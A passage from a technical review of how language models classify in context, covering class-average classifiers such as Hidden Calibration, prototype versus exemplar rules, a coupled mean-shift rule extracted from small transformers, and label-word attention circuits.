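| GPT2-XL | 30.5 | 41.7 | 37.9 | 47.4 |
| OPT-2.7B | 29.3 | 34.9 | 43.5 | 54.3 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 38.3 | 44.0 | 51.4 | 60.0 |

Cho and colleagues report an improvement of about 20% to 50% over methods based on label words. These must be relative gains, because Llama 2's rise from 44 to 60, for example, is 16 points, or 36%.

Some of Hidden Calibration's gain over the model's own answers comes from how poor those answers were. On AG News with eight demonstrations, Llama 2 scored 8.0 in all five runs. It was probably giving every item the same label, which would score about 10 if the four topics were equally common. Hidden Calibration scored 59. On an extra hate speech dataset, where 87% of items share one label, Hidden Calibration beat the models' own answers in only three of six cases.

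The averages also work without any in-context learning. With no demonstrations in the prompts, Hidden Calibration scored 49.2 for GPT2-XL, 49.4 for OPT-2.7B and 46.5 for Llama 2. With eight demonstrations, it scored 48.6, 57.1 and 58.3. The models must therefore have learned to separate many of these classes in training. Demonstrations improved the separation for OPT-2.7B and Llama 2 but not for GPT2-XL.

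### Why averages can beat the label words

If h is the last hidden state and w₁ and w₀ are the output vectors of two label words, which training has fixed, the gap between their logits is

(w₁ − w₀)·h.

For class averages c₁ and c₀, the gap between the squared distances is

‖h − c₀‖² − ‖h − c₁‖² = 2(c₁ − c₀)·h − (‖c₁‖² − ‖c₀‖²).

Both boundaries are flat, and they coincide only if w₁ − w₀ points in the same direction as c₁ − c₀ and the model's gap is zero halfway between the two averages. Cho and colleagues argue that nothing guarantees this, because people choose the label words for their meaning rather than for how well their vectors separate the classes. Some calibrations move the model's boundary without turning it, and others can turn it only within a limited range.

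To test this explanation, the researchers projected the hidden states onto the direction each method uses and measured how much the distributions of two classes overlapped. If the classes are equally common, half the overlapping area is the lowest error rate any rule using that projection could reach, so an overlap of 0.5 means an error rate of at least 25%. On OPT-2.7B, more demonstrations reduced the overlap for Hidden Calibration, but the overlap for the label words stayed high.

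Yang and colleagues, from the same group, later found that demonstrations helped mainly by improving the alignment of hidden states with the label words. In their account, early layers separate the classes and later layers align them with the label vectors. Model size may explain the apparent conflict, since their main model had 70 billion parameters and OPT-2.7B may do little of this alignment. A nearest-average classifier doesn't need the alignment step, because the researchers measure where the classes are. A later section describes the circuit the group has proposed for the whole process.

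The averages are fairly specific to one kind of text. On OPT-2.7B, Cho and colleagues computed averages for "positive", "neutral" and "negative" on one dataset and used them on another. Between restaurant and laptop reviews, averages from the other dataset beat the model's own answers by 21 to 29 points, compared with 37 to 39 for averages from the same dataset. Between the other pairs, which involved financial news or tweets, they scored from 4 points below the model's own answers to 10 points above. A model therefore could not store a single average for "positive" in its weights and use it for every task.

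### Sorting objects by prototypes and by examples

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared a prototype rule and an exemplar rule on vectors from Llama 3 70B. The prompts paired descriptions of everyday objects with the matching words, then gave a new description followed by an arrow. The researchers recorded the vector at the arrow in the second-to-last layer. With 24 of these pairs in the prompt, the model produced the right word for 89% of the objects.

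They then sorted 962 of the objects into 23 categories that people had assigned, such as animals and food. For the prototype rule, they left out one object at a time, averaged the remaining members of each category, and chose the closest average. For the exemplar rule, they gave each category the score

(1/n) Σ exp(−βd), summing over its n members,

where d is 1 minus the similarity between the left-out object and a member. With 48 demonstrations in the prompt, the prototype rule sorted 90.87% of the objects correctly and the exemplar rule 87.46%, a difference of about 33 objects.

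Xu and colleagues applied both rules to the model's vectors. The demonstrations paired descriptions with names, not categories, and the model never had to choose a category. The percentages therefore measure how well each rule recovers human categories from the vectors. They can't measure how well either rule matches the model's own category choices, because there are none to compare with.

The comparison is fairer to stored examples than one with a fixed kernel width, because the researchers tried values of β from a millionth to ten thousand and kept the best, which was 100. At that value, an example's weight falls by a factor of about 150 when its similarity drops by 0.05, so the closest examples have the most influence. Dividing by n also keeps large categories from being chosen for their size alone.

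Averaging may still not explain all of the prototype rule's lead. When β is tiny, the exemplar rule is almost a prototype rule, except that it favors compact classes, as derived earlier. An exemplar rule that corrected for compactness might do as well as the prototype rule.

In another experiment, which does concern the model's own answers, they paired the query's description with a meaningless symbol and put the pair in the prompt. When this was the only demonstration, the model copied the symbol. As they added correct pairs for other objects, the model increasingly gave the right word, even though the exact match was still in the prompt. A 1-NN rule would have kept returning the symbol. The result doesn't favour prototypes either, since the model could have learned the right word in training.

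Xu and colleagues themselves caution that language models do not necessarily draw on these representations when they generate ordinary text.

### What makes a prototype classifier accurate

*Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, from August 2026, gives a theory of when class averages classify well. In its main language task, each class is a possible next word in a children's story, with forms such as "say" and "said" merged. The task has 320 classes and no labelled demonstrations. The hidden-state vector comes from the token just before the word.

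The study's classifier scales each class average c to length 1 and scores an item x by the dot product

x·c / ‖c‖.

This gives the same labels as the nearest-average rule when all the averages have the same length. Each item of a class equals the class average plus a deviation, and the theory describes the deviations with a few quantities:

- R is the typical size of the deviations divided by the length of the class average.
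- σ² is the fraction of the deviations' variance that lies along a given class average. It has one value for the item's own class, σ(own)², and one for each rival class, σ(rival)².
- g is the cosine of the angle between the class's own average and a rival's.
- ρ is the correlation between the deviations along those two averages.

With only one rival and bell-shaped deviations, the theory gives the probability of a correct answer as

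Φ( (1 − g) / (R √(σ(own)² + σ(rival)² − 2ρ σ(own) σ(rival))) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Deviations cause errors only when they lie along the class averages. A class can therefore be very scattered and still be easy to classify, provided that most of the scatter lies in other directions.

The next table compares the smallest and largest Qwen3 models in the study. The rival is the class with the largest share of the deviations along its average. The second-to-last row applies the formula above to the average values, so it is only a rough illustration.

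| | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| R | 1.98 | 2.20 |
| σ(rival) | 0.241 | 0.175 |
| σ(own) / σ(rival) | 0.85 | 1.01 |
| g | 0.576 | 0.503 |
| ρ | 0.515 | 0.451 |
| Chance of beating this rival | 83% | 89% |
| Prototype accuracy over 320 words | 41% | 57% |

The nearest-centroid classifier does better on the larger model, even though that model's classes are more scattered relative to the length of their averages. Less of the scatter points towards the strongest competing class, and the angles between the class averages are larger. In both models, deviations from the class average are about twice as long as the average itself, so the classes are arranged around their averages without forming tight clusters.

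The full theory includes the 20 strongest rivals of each class. For Qwen3 32B, its predictions correlated at 0.955 with the actual accuracy for each word, after the researchers increased R by a fitted 12% because extreme deviations are more common than a bell curve predicts. The code is "sparse" because few rivals matter. In three language models of 8 to 13 billion parameters, 32 to 36 rivals on average included the strongest competitor for 90% of a word's examples. These rivals are often related in meaning to the word. For example, the main rivals of "happy" include "proud" and "glad".

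Randomly rotating each class's deviations around its average, without changing their size, raised prototype accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B from 55% to 100%. In the formula, σ falls to about 0.016 because a random direction in a 4,096-dimensional space contains about 1/4,096 of the variance. The deviations therefore almost never bring a hidden state closer to another class's average than to its own.

This is causal evidence about the prototype classifier, as the study describes it, but not about the model's own predictions. The researchers rotated recorded vectors and rescored them with the classifier, without putting the rotated vectors back into the model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model's predictions would have improved or collapsed. The classifier also worked best one to three layers before the last, whereas the model's output comes from the last layer.

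### Information that a model contains and information that it uses

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) states that being able to decode a feature from a model's activations does not imply that the model relies on it. The activations may contain information that no later step uses, or that a later step uses differently from the researchers' classifier.

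Hidden Calibration is a clear case of the second possibility. The model's last step takes dot products of the hidden state with fixed word vectors, so it doesn't compare the hidden state with the researchers' averages. If the model uses class averages, it must do so in earlier layers.

A classifier that outperforms the model must disagree with it. If the model is right on 60% of items and a nearest-average classifier on 75%, they give different answers on at least 15% of items. The more Hidden Calibration improves on a model's accuracy, the worse it must describe the model's errors. Measuring the task accuracy of a hidden-state classifier therefore cannot replace fitting rules to the model's own answers, as in the experiment with six learners.

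*Linguistic Collapse* (2024) defines a measure of agreement, the share of items on which the model's output layer and a nearest-average classifier choose the same word from the same hidden state. This measure would help connect the two kinds of study. High agreement would show that the averages describe the output well, but not that the model computes them.

### Changing the averages inside the model

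To find out what information a model uses, researchers have to change its activations and see how its answers change. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* describes one such test, by Elazar and colleagues. They found the direction a linear classifier could use to predict a feature, removed it from the activations, and measured how much the model's performance changed. For two classes, one could also remove the direction c₁ − c₀. A drop in performance would show that the model needs information along that direction, but not that it uses a prototype rule, because a linear classifier or an exemplar rule could need the same information.

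*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a stricter approach. The researcher writes a simple model of the computation with named variables and matches each variable to some of the network's activations. The researcher then sets a variable to a new value and makes the corresponding change to the matching activations. The simple model's answer and the network's answer should change in the same way. For the prototype rule, the variables would be the class averages and the query's vector.

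In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark used class averages to change a model's activations. The classes were true and false statements, not classes defined by demonstrations. They computed the difference between the average activations of the two classes, added it to the activations of false statements, and subtracted it from those of true ones. They then measured how much this changed the model's preference for "TRUE" over "FALSE", as a fraction of the normal gap in that preference between true and false statements, so an effect of 1 closes the whole gap.

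In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, averages from statements about cities had an effect of 0.85 on false statements and 0.97 on true ones, although the test statements were about a different subject. A direction from logistic regression had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52. *MURANO* (2026) reproduced the result for averages, with effects of 0.88 and 0.98. In the 70-billion-parameter model, averages had a smaller advantage on false statements, with an effect of 0.81 compared with 0.61 for logistic regression. On true statements, logistic regression had the larger effect, at 1.00 compared with 0.95.

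These experiments show that the model's answers depend on activations along the line between the class averages, but not that the model measures distances to those averages. For any flat boundary w·h + b = 0 with c₁ on the positive side and c₀ on the negative side, w·(c₁ − c₀) is positive, so adding c₁ − c₀ always pushes the answer towards class 1. The intervention would therefore work on almost any accurate linear classifier, including one that never computes an average.

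A more specific test would move the average of one class's demonstrations and leave the query's vector alone. If v is the shift in the average m, the prototype rule's score for that class, −‖q − m‖², changes by

2v·(q − m) − ‖v‖².

The effect depends on where the query is. In the six-point example from the first section, class A has its average at 0 and class B at 6. Moving A's average to 2 moves the boundary from 3 to 4, so a query at 3.5 changes from B to A. A query at −5 keeps the label A, but A's lead over B in squared distance falls from 96 to 72. An intervention that only made the model favour A would strengthen A for both queries.

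Researchers could also run the previous section's outlier test on activations, shifting either all n demonstrations of a class by a vector v or just one of them by nv. Both shifts move the class average by v, so a difference in the model's answers would be evidence against the prototype rule. Researchers would have to apply the shift before the last layer, where Hidden Calibration computes its averages.

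## An algorithm read from the weights of small trained transformers

In *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026) extracted the classification algorithm from the weights of small transformers trained only on in-context classification, instead of inferring it from the networks' answers. Each layer moves every demonstration's vector towards those of demonstrations with similar features and the same label, and moves the query's vector towards those of the demonstrations it resembles. With suitable settings, this makes each class more compact relative to the distances between classes, so the vectors become prototype-like even though no position has to store a class average. There is good evidence that the small networks use an update of this form, but it is much less clear that language models do.

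### The task and the networks

Each prompt has three hidden class vectors of length 1, pointing in random directions in seven dimensions. Every example is drawn from a normal distribution centred on the origin, and its class is the one whose vector has the largest dot product with it. The network receives 64 labelled examples and a query. The classes have no gap between them, so many points lie very close to a boundary.

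A token consists of seven feature coordinates and three label coordinates, such as (0, 1, 0) for the second class. The query's label coordinates start at zero, and after the last layer they hold the network's scores for the three classes.

The networks have one, two or five layers, each consisting only of a single softmax attention head. Every demonstration can attend to every other one, but no token can attend to the query. Lutz and colleagues trained the networks on 20,000 batches of 8,192 new prompts. The trained networks were about as accurate as logistic regression and a linear support vector machine fitted separately to each prompt, and deeper networks were more accurate.

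### Shuffling the coordinates

Two 10-by-10 matrices determine what a layer does. One sets the match scores between tokens, and the other sets what attention adds to each token. After ordinary training, neither matrix shows much visible structure, because many different weights can compute the same function and this training does not favour the ones that are easiest to read.

The task has symmetries that help with this. Swapping the second and fifth features in every example and in the query doesn't change the correct answer, and renaming the classes only renames it. Lutz and colleagues made each layer respect these symmetries during training. They shuffle the seven feature coordinates and, separately, the three label coordinates, apply attention, reverse the shuffle, and add the result to the original tokens:

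Z ← Z + Attention(ZP)Pᵀ.

Here Z is the table of tokens, P is the shuffle and Pᵀ reverses it. The weights could adapt to a fixed shuffle, so the researchers draw a new one for every prompt and layer. Weights that treat one feature differently from another then give erratic results, and training removes the differences. After training, the shuffling is no longer needed.

A matrix that works identically under every such shuffle can contain at most six different numbers, so the shuffling alone explains much of the pattern. Training brought the entries that would mix different features, or features with labels, close to zero, which left three numbers per matrix. One of these was always close to −1/3 of another, which amounts to subtracting the average of the three label coordinates. That leaves two numbers per matrix and four per layer.

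*Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms* (Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues, 2025) had already extracted an update rule from linear-attention transformers that filled in missing blocks of matrices. The newer work extracts one from transformers with softmax attention.

### The update rule

Let xᵢ be the features of token i, and yᵢ its label coordinates after subtracting their average. One layer computes

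aᵢⱼ = exp(α xᵢ·xⱼ + γ yᵢ·yⱼ) / Σₖ exp(α xᵢ·xₖ + γ yᵢ·yₖ)

xᵢ ← xᵢ + α′ Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ

yᵢ ← yᵢ + γ′ Σⱼ aᵢⱼyⱼ.

The index i covers the demonstrations and the query, while j and k cover only the demonstrations. The symbols mean the following:

- aᵢⱼ is the attention that token i gives to demonstration j. For each i, these weights sum to one.
- α sets how much similar features increase attention.
- γ sets how much matching labels increase attention.
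- α′ sets how far the features move.
- γ′ sets how much label information a token takes in.

The same attention weights update both features and labels. Each layer has its own four values, so the rule uses 20 numbers to describe a five-layer network.

The query has no label at first, so in the first layer its attention depends only on features. The query's scores after that layer are the softmax vote, derived earlier, of the stored examples. Later layers repeat the vote after all the points have moved.

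### Two updates by hand

Suppose there are two classes and one feature. Class A has demonstrations at 0.5 and 1.5, class B has them at −0.5 and −1.5, and the query is at 0.2. With two classes, a single number s, the score for A minus the score for B, can replace the label coordinates. It starts at 1 for the A demonstrations, −1 for the B demonstrations and 0 for the query, and yᵢ·yⱼ equals sᵢsⱼ/2.

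The values α = 1 and γ = 5 come from a simulation by Lutz and colleagues. Their simulation used step sizes of α′ = 0.08 and γ′ = 0.1, but here both are 0.5 so that the changes are visible after two updates.

The A demonstration at 0.5 has a match score of 0.5 × 0.5 + 2.5 = 2.75 with itself and 3.25 with the other A demonstration. Its scores with the B demonstrations are −2.75 and −3.25. The softmax turns the four scores into weights of 0.377, 0.621, 0.002 and 0.001, which give a weighted average of 1.12. Adding half of that, 0.56, moves the demonstration to 1.06.

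The query's match scores are 0.1 and 0.3 with A, and −0.1 and −0.3 with B, so its attention weights are 0.27 and 0.33 for A, and 0.22 and 0.18 for B. The weighted average is 0.25, so the query moves to 0.32. Its attention weights total 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B, so its s becomes 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.10.

| | Start | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A demonstrations | 0.5 and 1.5 | 1.06 and 2.16 | 2.01 and 3.19 |
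| B demonstrations | −0.5 and −1.5 | −1.06 and −2.16 | −2.01 and −3.19 |
| Distance between class averages | 2 | 3.22 | 5.20 |
| Distance between the two A demonstrations | 1 | 1.10 | 1.18 |
| That distance as a share of the one between averages | 50% | 34% | 23% |
| Query | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| Query's score for A minus its score for B | 0 | 0.10 | 0.63 |

The query's small initial preference for A grows quickly. After the first update, the query is closer to A and has a weak A label, and both changes increase its attention to A. A's share of the attention rises to 86% in the second update and above 99.99% in a third, which raises the score difference to 1.76.

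The distance between the two A demonstrations grows slightly, but the distance between the classes grows much faster, so class A becomes more compact only relative to that distance.

### Mean shift with labels

Lutz and colleagues call the process a coupled mean shift. Ordinary mean shift is a clustering method that repeatedly moves a point to a weighted average of the data, in which nearby points count more. Each step moves the point to where the data are denser (Carreira-Perpiñán, 2015, *A review of mean-shift algorithms for clustering*). In the basic version, the data stay fixed while each moving point approaches a peak in density. In "blurring" mean shift, the whole dataset moves at every step, which is closer to what happens in the transformer.

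The transformer adds the average to the old vector instead of replacing the vector with it. If m is the weighted average for a token at x, dividing the result by 1 + α′ gives

(x + α′m)/(1 + α′) = x + (α′/(1 + α′))(m − x).

The token therefore moves a fraction α′/(1 + α′) of the way to its local average, apart from an overall increase in length. With α′ = 0.08, this is about 7% per layer. The increase in length also makes attention more selective from layer to layer, because longer vectors have larger dot products.

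Labels also help to keep the classes apart. According to Carreira-Perpiñán, blurring mean shift with a Gaussian kernel first forms tight clusters but eventually merges all the points into one. In the first layer of the transformer's rule with γ = 5, a demonstration with a different label gets about 0.7% of the weight it would otherwise have. The label coordinates then grow, so the weight across classes usually becomes even smaller.

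Feature similarity is still essential for the query. If α were zero, the query would attend equally to every demonstration in the first layer, and its position could not affect its label.

### Do ordinary networks follow the same rule?

The equations come from networks trained with shuffling. To find out whether ordinary networks behave in the same way, Lutz and colleagues compared the two kinds on identical prompts:

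- **Predictions.** After they averaged five training runs of each kind, the probabilities for the correct class agreed with an R² above 0.98 over 10,000 prompts.
- **Sensitivity to the query.** They measured how each class score changes when the query moves slightly. The rank correlation between the two kinds of network was above 0.95.
- **Influence of each demonstration.** They measured how much the scores change when one demonstration moves slightly. Here the correlation was about 0.8.

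The two correlations were about as high as those between ordinary networks from different training runs, and they were close to zero when the prompts differed. Averaging removes differences between individual runs, which somewhat inflates the R² for the predictions. Accuracy also matched closely as the number of layers varied from 2 to 16, demonstrations from 8 to 40 and features from 6 to 18.

The simplified equations match less closely. The version with three numbers per matrix predicts the ordinary network's outputs with an R² of about 0.96, and the version with two reaches about 0.9. The drop may come from how the researchers set the remaining numbers. Subtracting the label average shouldn't cause it, because the subtraction changes neither the attention weights nor the differences between class scores when every demonstration has a label.

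These checks compare outputs and how they respond to small changes in the input, so networks that work differently in their middle layers could still pass. Comparing attention weights layer by layer would be more direct, because these weights don't depend on which coordinates a network uses internally.

The form of the update is also better established than its effect in the trained networks. Lutz and colleagues show classes moving apart in simulations, with constants chosen by hand and kept the same in every layer. A trained network has different values in each layer, and a negative α′ would push demonstrations away from their local averages. Tracking the demonstrations through the trained networks would show whether their classes become more compact.

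### What the theorem guarantees

Lutz and colleagues analyse the case where γ is so much larger than α that demonstrations attend only to their own class. They prove that every demonstration stays on the correct side of the true boundaries. The update adds an average of points from the same class, which are all on the same side of each boundary, and because the boundaries pass through the origin, the sum stays on that side too. The class averages also move apart, measured across the true boundaries and summed over all pairs of classes. This measure would increase even if every vector only became longer, so its increase doesn't prove that the classes become easier to separate.

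The main theorem concerns the query, and has four conditions:

- The query has a larger dot product with every demonstration of its own class than with any other demonstration. Call the smallest difference Δ.
- All dot products between demonstrations of that class are larger than those between one of them and a demonstration of another class. Call the smallest difference Γ.
- The classes have equally many demonstrations, no vector is longer than 1, and the step size α′ is below 1.
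- The feature setting α is large enough that αΔ ≥ log K + log(1 + 2/min(Δ, Γ)), where K is the number of classes.

The theorem then guarantees that Δ grows by a factor of at least 1 + α′ per layer on average. After enough layers, the correct class's lead in the query's scores also grows exponentially, at a rate set by γ′.

These conditions are demanding. With three classes and both differences equal to 0.1, α must be at least 41, which corresponds to a very narrow kernel width of about 0.05 in the notation of the earlier sections. When the vectors have equal length, the first condition also guarantees that a 1-NN rule would already classify the query correctly. The theorem therefore shows that the process strengthens an initially correct preference, but not that it can correct a wrong one.

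The prompts used in training would almost never meet the second condition. Only two of the seven dimensions affect the class, because the labels depend on differences between three class vectors. The other five add so much variation that two demonstrations of the same class have a negative dot product roughly a third of the time. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the networks' accuracy on these prompts, which is an experimental result.

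### Nearest centres, wrong labels and missing labels

Lutz and colleagues also trained networks on three variants of the task. The same block pattern appeared in the weights each time, although the constants could differ.

The first variant assigns each point to the nearest of several hidden centres. With five classes, the transformer was more accurate than both 1-NN and a vote among the five nearest neighbours. The comparison didn't include a classifier that averages the demonstrations, so it doesn't show whether the transformer does better than an ordinary prototype rule.

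In the second variant, where 30% of the labels are wrong, the transformer performed about as well as logistic regression and the support vector machine. The update rule may explain this. With three classes, 70% of the demonstrations from a class keep their correct label, while each wrong label appears on only about 15%, so averages over many demonstrations still favour the correct class.

The third variant gives the best evidence that the network does more than apply a simple rule to fixed vectors. Each prompt had eight labelled examples and 0, 8, 24 or 120 unlabelled ones, whose label coordinates were all zero. The researchers also shifted every point by 0.5 in the direction of its class vector, which made the classes slightly more distinct. The transformer's accuracy rose from about 75% to over 80% as the number of unlabelled examples grew. Logistic regression and the support vector machine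 didn't improve, because they can learn only from labelled examples.

Under the extracted rule, an unlabelled example can receive label information from its neighbours and pass it on in later layers. It also helps to show where the points of a class are concentrated. When the researchers replaced the unlabelled examples with random noise, the transformer no longer outperformed the support vector machine, so the extra tokens alone don't explain the gain. With fixed vectors, the prototype, exemplar and nearest-neighbour rules make no use of unlabelled examples, so they could not produce this gain.

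The researchers also simulated the extracted rule on two-dimensional shapes, without training new networks. It separated concentric circles fairly well, which a prototype rule on the original points could not do, but it failed on interlocking spirals at every setting they tried. They attribute the failure partly to the two spirals having almost the same average, though this can't be the whole explanation because concentric circles also share an average.

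### Prototype-like vectors without stored prototypes

The extracted rule makes vectors prototype-like by repeatedly adding averages to them. In the simplest case, each demonstration gives equal attention to every member of its class and none to other classes. Its vector is the class average m plus a deviation. An update adds α′m, so the average grows by a factor of 1 + α′ while the deviation stays the same. After L layers, the vector is

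(1 + α′)ᴸ m + deviation.

With α′ = 0.08, the deviation's size relative to the class average falls to 68% of its original value after five layers, and to about 10% after 30. Each demonstration is then a mix of the class average and what remains of its own position. The model still compares the query with all the demonstrations rather than with one stored average. When α is above zero, attention weights are larger between similar demonstrations of the same class, so each demonstration moves towards a slightly different average.

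This is a concrete example of the problem with fitting simple rules to final-layer vectors, as Xiong and colleagues did. A demonstration that starts among members of another class can gradually move towards its own class. In the first layer it can strongly influence nearby queries, but a 1-NN rule applied to the last layer might not capture this influence at all.

### How this differs from gradient descent

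Lutz and colleagues call gradient descent a misleading description of in-context classification. In its usual form, gradient descent keeps the examples fixed and changes a weight vector. In the transformers that Zhang and Cao construct for two classes, that weight vector θ has a token of its own. Let zᵢ be the features of example i multiplied by its label, +1 or −1, so that θ·zᵢ is positive when θ classifies the example correctly. Each layer then computes

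θ ← θ + η Σ aᵢzᵢ, with aᵢ = exp(−θ·zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−θ·zⱼ).

Because of the minus sign, the examples θ classifies worst receive the most attention. An example with θ·z = −1 gets about 20 times the weight of one with θ·z = 2. In Lutz and colleagues' rule, with positive constants, the examples most similar to a token receive the most attention, whether or not the network would classify them correctly.

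The two studies also trained their networks differently. Zhang and Cao trained a single layer to reproduce a gradient step and then applied it repeatedly, showing that softmax attention can learn gradient descent when that is the target. Lutz and colleagues trained their networks only to predict labels.

However, some versions of gradient descent also change the features. When von Oswald and colleagues trained deeper transformers with linear attention on regression, plain gradient descent no longer described them well. A variant called GD++ did. It also transforms the inputs at every step by

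xⱼ ← (I − γXXᵀ)xⱼ,

where I is the identity matrix, the columns of X are the inputs and γ is a fitted constant unrelated to the one above. This shrinks the directions in which the inputs are largest and makes the regression easier to solve. Unlike the coupled mean shift, the transformation doesn't depend on the labels. The two accounts also treat label coordinates differently. In the gradient-descent account, they hold the error that remains, which shrinks as the fit improves. In the coupled mean shift with positive γ′, they grow.

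The restriction to one attention head may partly explain why gradient descent did not appear. He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained one-layer softmax transformers on regression. With one head, the network learned to average the labels of similar examples. With two or more, it came close to one step of gradient descent and made smaller errors. The extra heads help because one head can favour similar examples while another favours dissimilar ones. If the match scores sᵢ are small, subtracting the second head's weights from the first's leaves approximately

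2(sᵢ − average score)/n,

which is linear in the score, as a gradient step requires. A classifier with several heads might therefore learn something closer to gradient descent, and repeating the shuffling experiment with two heads would test this.

### From small networks to language models

The networks also lack the feed-forward blocks that language models have between attention layers, which can transform each token in ways that attention alone cannot. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a small transformer with such a block could solve curved regression problems by fitting a linear model to the transformed inputs. A language model could transform its text representations first and then draw the examples of each class together. In that case, the extracted rule might describe some middle layers but not the whole network.

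Language models also normalise the lengths of their vectors, which changes how clustering proceeds. *Normalization in Attention Dynamics* (2025) compares several designs mathematically. If a model normalises vectors only when a layer reads them, the stored vectors keep growing, so each addition changes their direction less and clustering slows down. Normalising after each layer avoids this slowdown. Longer vectors make attention more selective in the networks without normalisation, but not in either of these designs.

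*Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (2025) reports that tokens still formed clusters pointing in similar directions in the later layers of a 24-layer language model with both normalisation and feed-forward blocks. GPT-2 behaved similarly. But these clusters form without a classification task, so finding them in a language model is weak evidence for the coupled mean shift. Its distinctive prediction is that a demonstration's vector should move when the labels of other demonstrations change, even if its own text and label stay the same.

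Another limit is that the small networks let every demonstration attend to all the others, whereas a language model that reads from left to right lets each one attend only to those before it. The first demonstration could never move towards the rest of its class, while the hundredth could draw on 99 others, so classes should become more compact among later demonstrations. Xiong and colleagues found such a change on some axes, though other processes could also cause it.

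The small networks receive each example and its label in a single token, with features and labels in separate coordinates. In a text prompt the label comes after the example, so a language model must first combine the two. When von Oswald and colleagues gave a two-layer transformer inputs and labels as alternating tokens, it matched only one step of gradient descent. The first layer seemed to copy each label into the same token as its input, which left one layer for learning. The shuffling method also relies on knowing which coordinates are interchangeable, and no such symmetry is known for the coordinates inside a language model. Extracting an equally complete rule from a language model would therefore require a different method.

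## How pretrained models carry label information from examples to the query

Researchers study how pretrained language models use demonstrations by cutting connections between positions in the prompt, or replacing the activations that pass along them, and checking how the model's answers change. The results suggest that much of the information about the demonstrations collects at their label words, and that attention at the end of the prompt retrieves it from there. This has the form of an exemplar mechanism, because each demonstration stays separately available. It is much less certain that the model favours the demonstrations most similar to the query, beyond favouring those of the same class. Nobody has yet read a complete classification rule from the weights of a pretrained language model, as Lutz and colleagues did for small networks.

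### From induction heads to label words

Induction heads are the second half of a circuit that Elhage and colleagues described in 2021. Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again. A head in an earlier layer writes a record of "Harry" into the position of "Potter". At the second "Harry", the induction head finds that record and copies "Potter" as the next word. The same circuit can classify a query by copying labels from similar examples if it can match similar sentences instead of repeated words.

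In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on four text classification datasets. Blocking label words from attending to the preceding text changed the models' answers considerably in the first five layers but had little effect in the last five. In the deeper layers, the attention from the end of the prompt to each label word predicted the model's answer fairly well (a score of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Wang and colleagues call label words anchors because early layers gather information there and later layers extract it. But their main prompts had only one demonstration per class. That demonstration is also the class average, so the prototype, exemplar and 1-NN rules all give the same labels.

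Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, examined individual heads in Llama-7B and GPT-J, using "foo" and "bar" as labels and two demonstrations per class. In each model they found six heads that favoured "foo" and six that favoured "bar". They report that disabling these heads reduced accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%, but the 24.4% covers only prompts where the disabled heads favoured the correct label. On the other prompts accuracy rose to about 99%, so the average over both is about 62%. The heads clearly matter, but disabling them lowered overall accuracy by less than the reported drop.

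When Yu and Ananiadou swapped the labels, changing the correct answer from "foo" to "bar", attention moved from the "foo" positions to the "bar" positions. They propose that each head measures how similar the query is to each demonstration, and transfers more of that demonstration's label when the similarity is higher.

### Encoding, merging and retrieving

Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, combine these ideas into a three-step circuit. They studied Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Falcon (7 and 40 billion) on six datasets of reviews, financial news, questions and news topics. Most prompts had four demonstrations formatted like "sentence: a joy to watch sentiment: positive". The colon just before the label is central to their account.

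In the first step, the vector at this colon comes to represent the preceding text. The researchers compared 512 such vectors with vectors from BGE M3, a separate network for representing sentences. For each text, they listed the 64 most similar texts according to each network and measured the overlap between the two lists, which would be 12.5% by chance. In Llama 3 70B, the overlap grew over roughly the first 28 of 80 layers and was higher with more demonstrations in the prompt.

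They also trained nearest-average classifiers on the vectors of 256 other inputs. The classifier at layer 34 was 84% accurate, compared with 66% for the model's own answers. Hidden Calibration, from the same group, showed a similar gap.

Next, attention heads copy the colon's vector to the label position. Many heads at the label position give the colon at least five times the attention that an even spread would. Replacing the label with a wrong one barely changed the number of such heads, so they copy the vector whether or not the label fits the text. A classifier trained on the colons' vectors also worked on the labels' vectors, though it worked better when the label was correct. Cho and colleagues suggest that a wrong label partly cancels the conflicting information from the text, which would help explain why wrong labels often do little harm.

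In the last step, heads at the query's colon attend to the label positions and copy from them. If this is similarity-based retrieval, the heads should attend more to labels from the query's class. Some heads strongly favoured these labels, but more than half of the heads that attended to labels did not meet the researchers' criterion for attending to the correct ones. A head that attends evenly to all the labels conveys only how often each label appears, not which demonstrations resemble the query.

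### The effect of cutting each connection

Cho and colleagues tested whether the three steps affect the model's answers by cutting the corresponding attention connections in Llama 3 8B, which had an accuracy of 68.6% without any cuts. As a control, they cut the same number of randomly chosen connections.

| Connection cut in all layers | Change in accuracy (points) | Change with random cuts (points) |
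|---|---|---|
| Demonstration text to its colon | −30.6 | −1.6 |
| Query text to its colon | −28.4 | −0.6 |
| Demonstration's colon to its label | −3.4 | −0.2 |
| Demonstrations' labels to the query's colon | −10.2 | −0.1 |

Without any demonstrations, accuracy was 17.9 points below normal. Cutting the path from the labels to the query lowered accuracy by 10.2 points, so a substantial part of the demonstrations' benefit must reach the answer by another route. The query's colon may copy from earlier colons, where the model has already computed predictions for earlier demonstrations. Cutting the connections among colons lowered accuracy by 1.6 points.

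The merging step has the weakest support. If labels received the text's meaning only through the colon, cutting the connection from the colon to the labels should hurt performance about as much as cutting the path from the labels to the query, but performance fell by only 3.4 points. This is probably because label positions also attend directly to the words of the text. Both of the later circuit studies described below found such direct connections.

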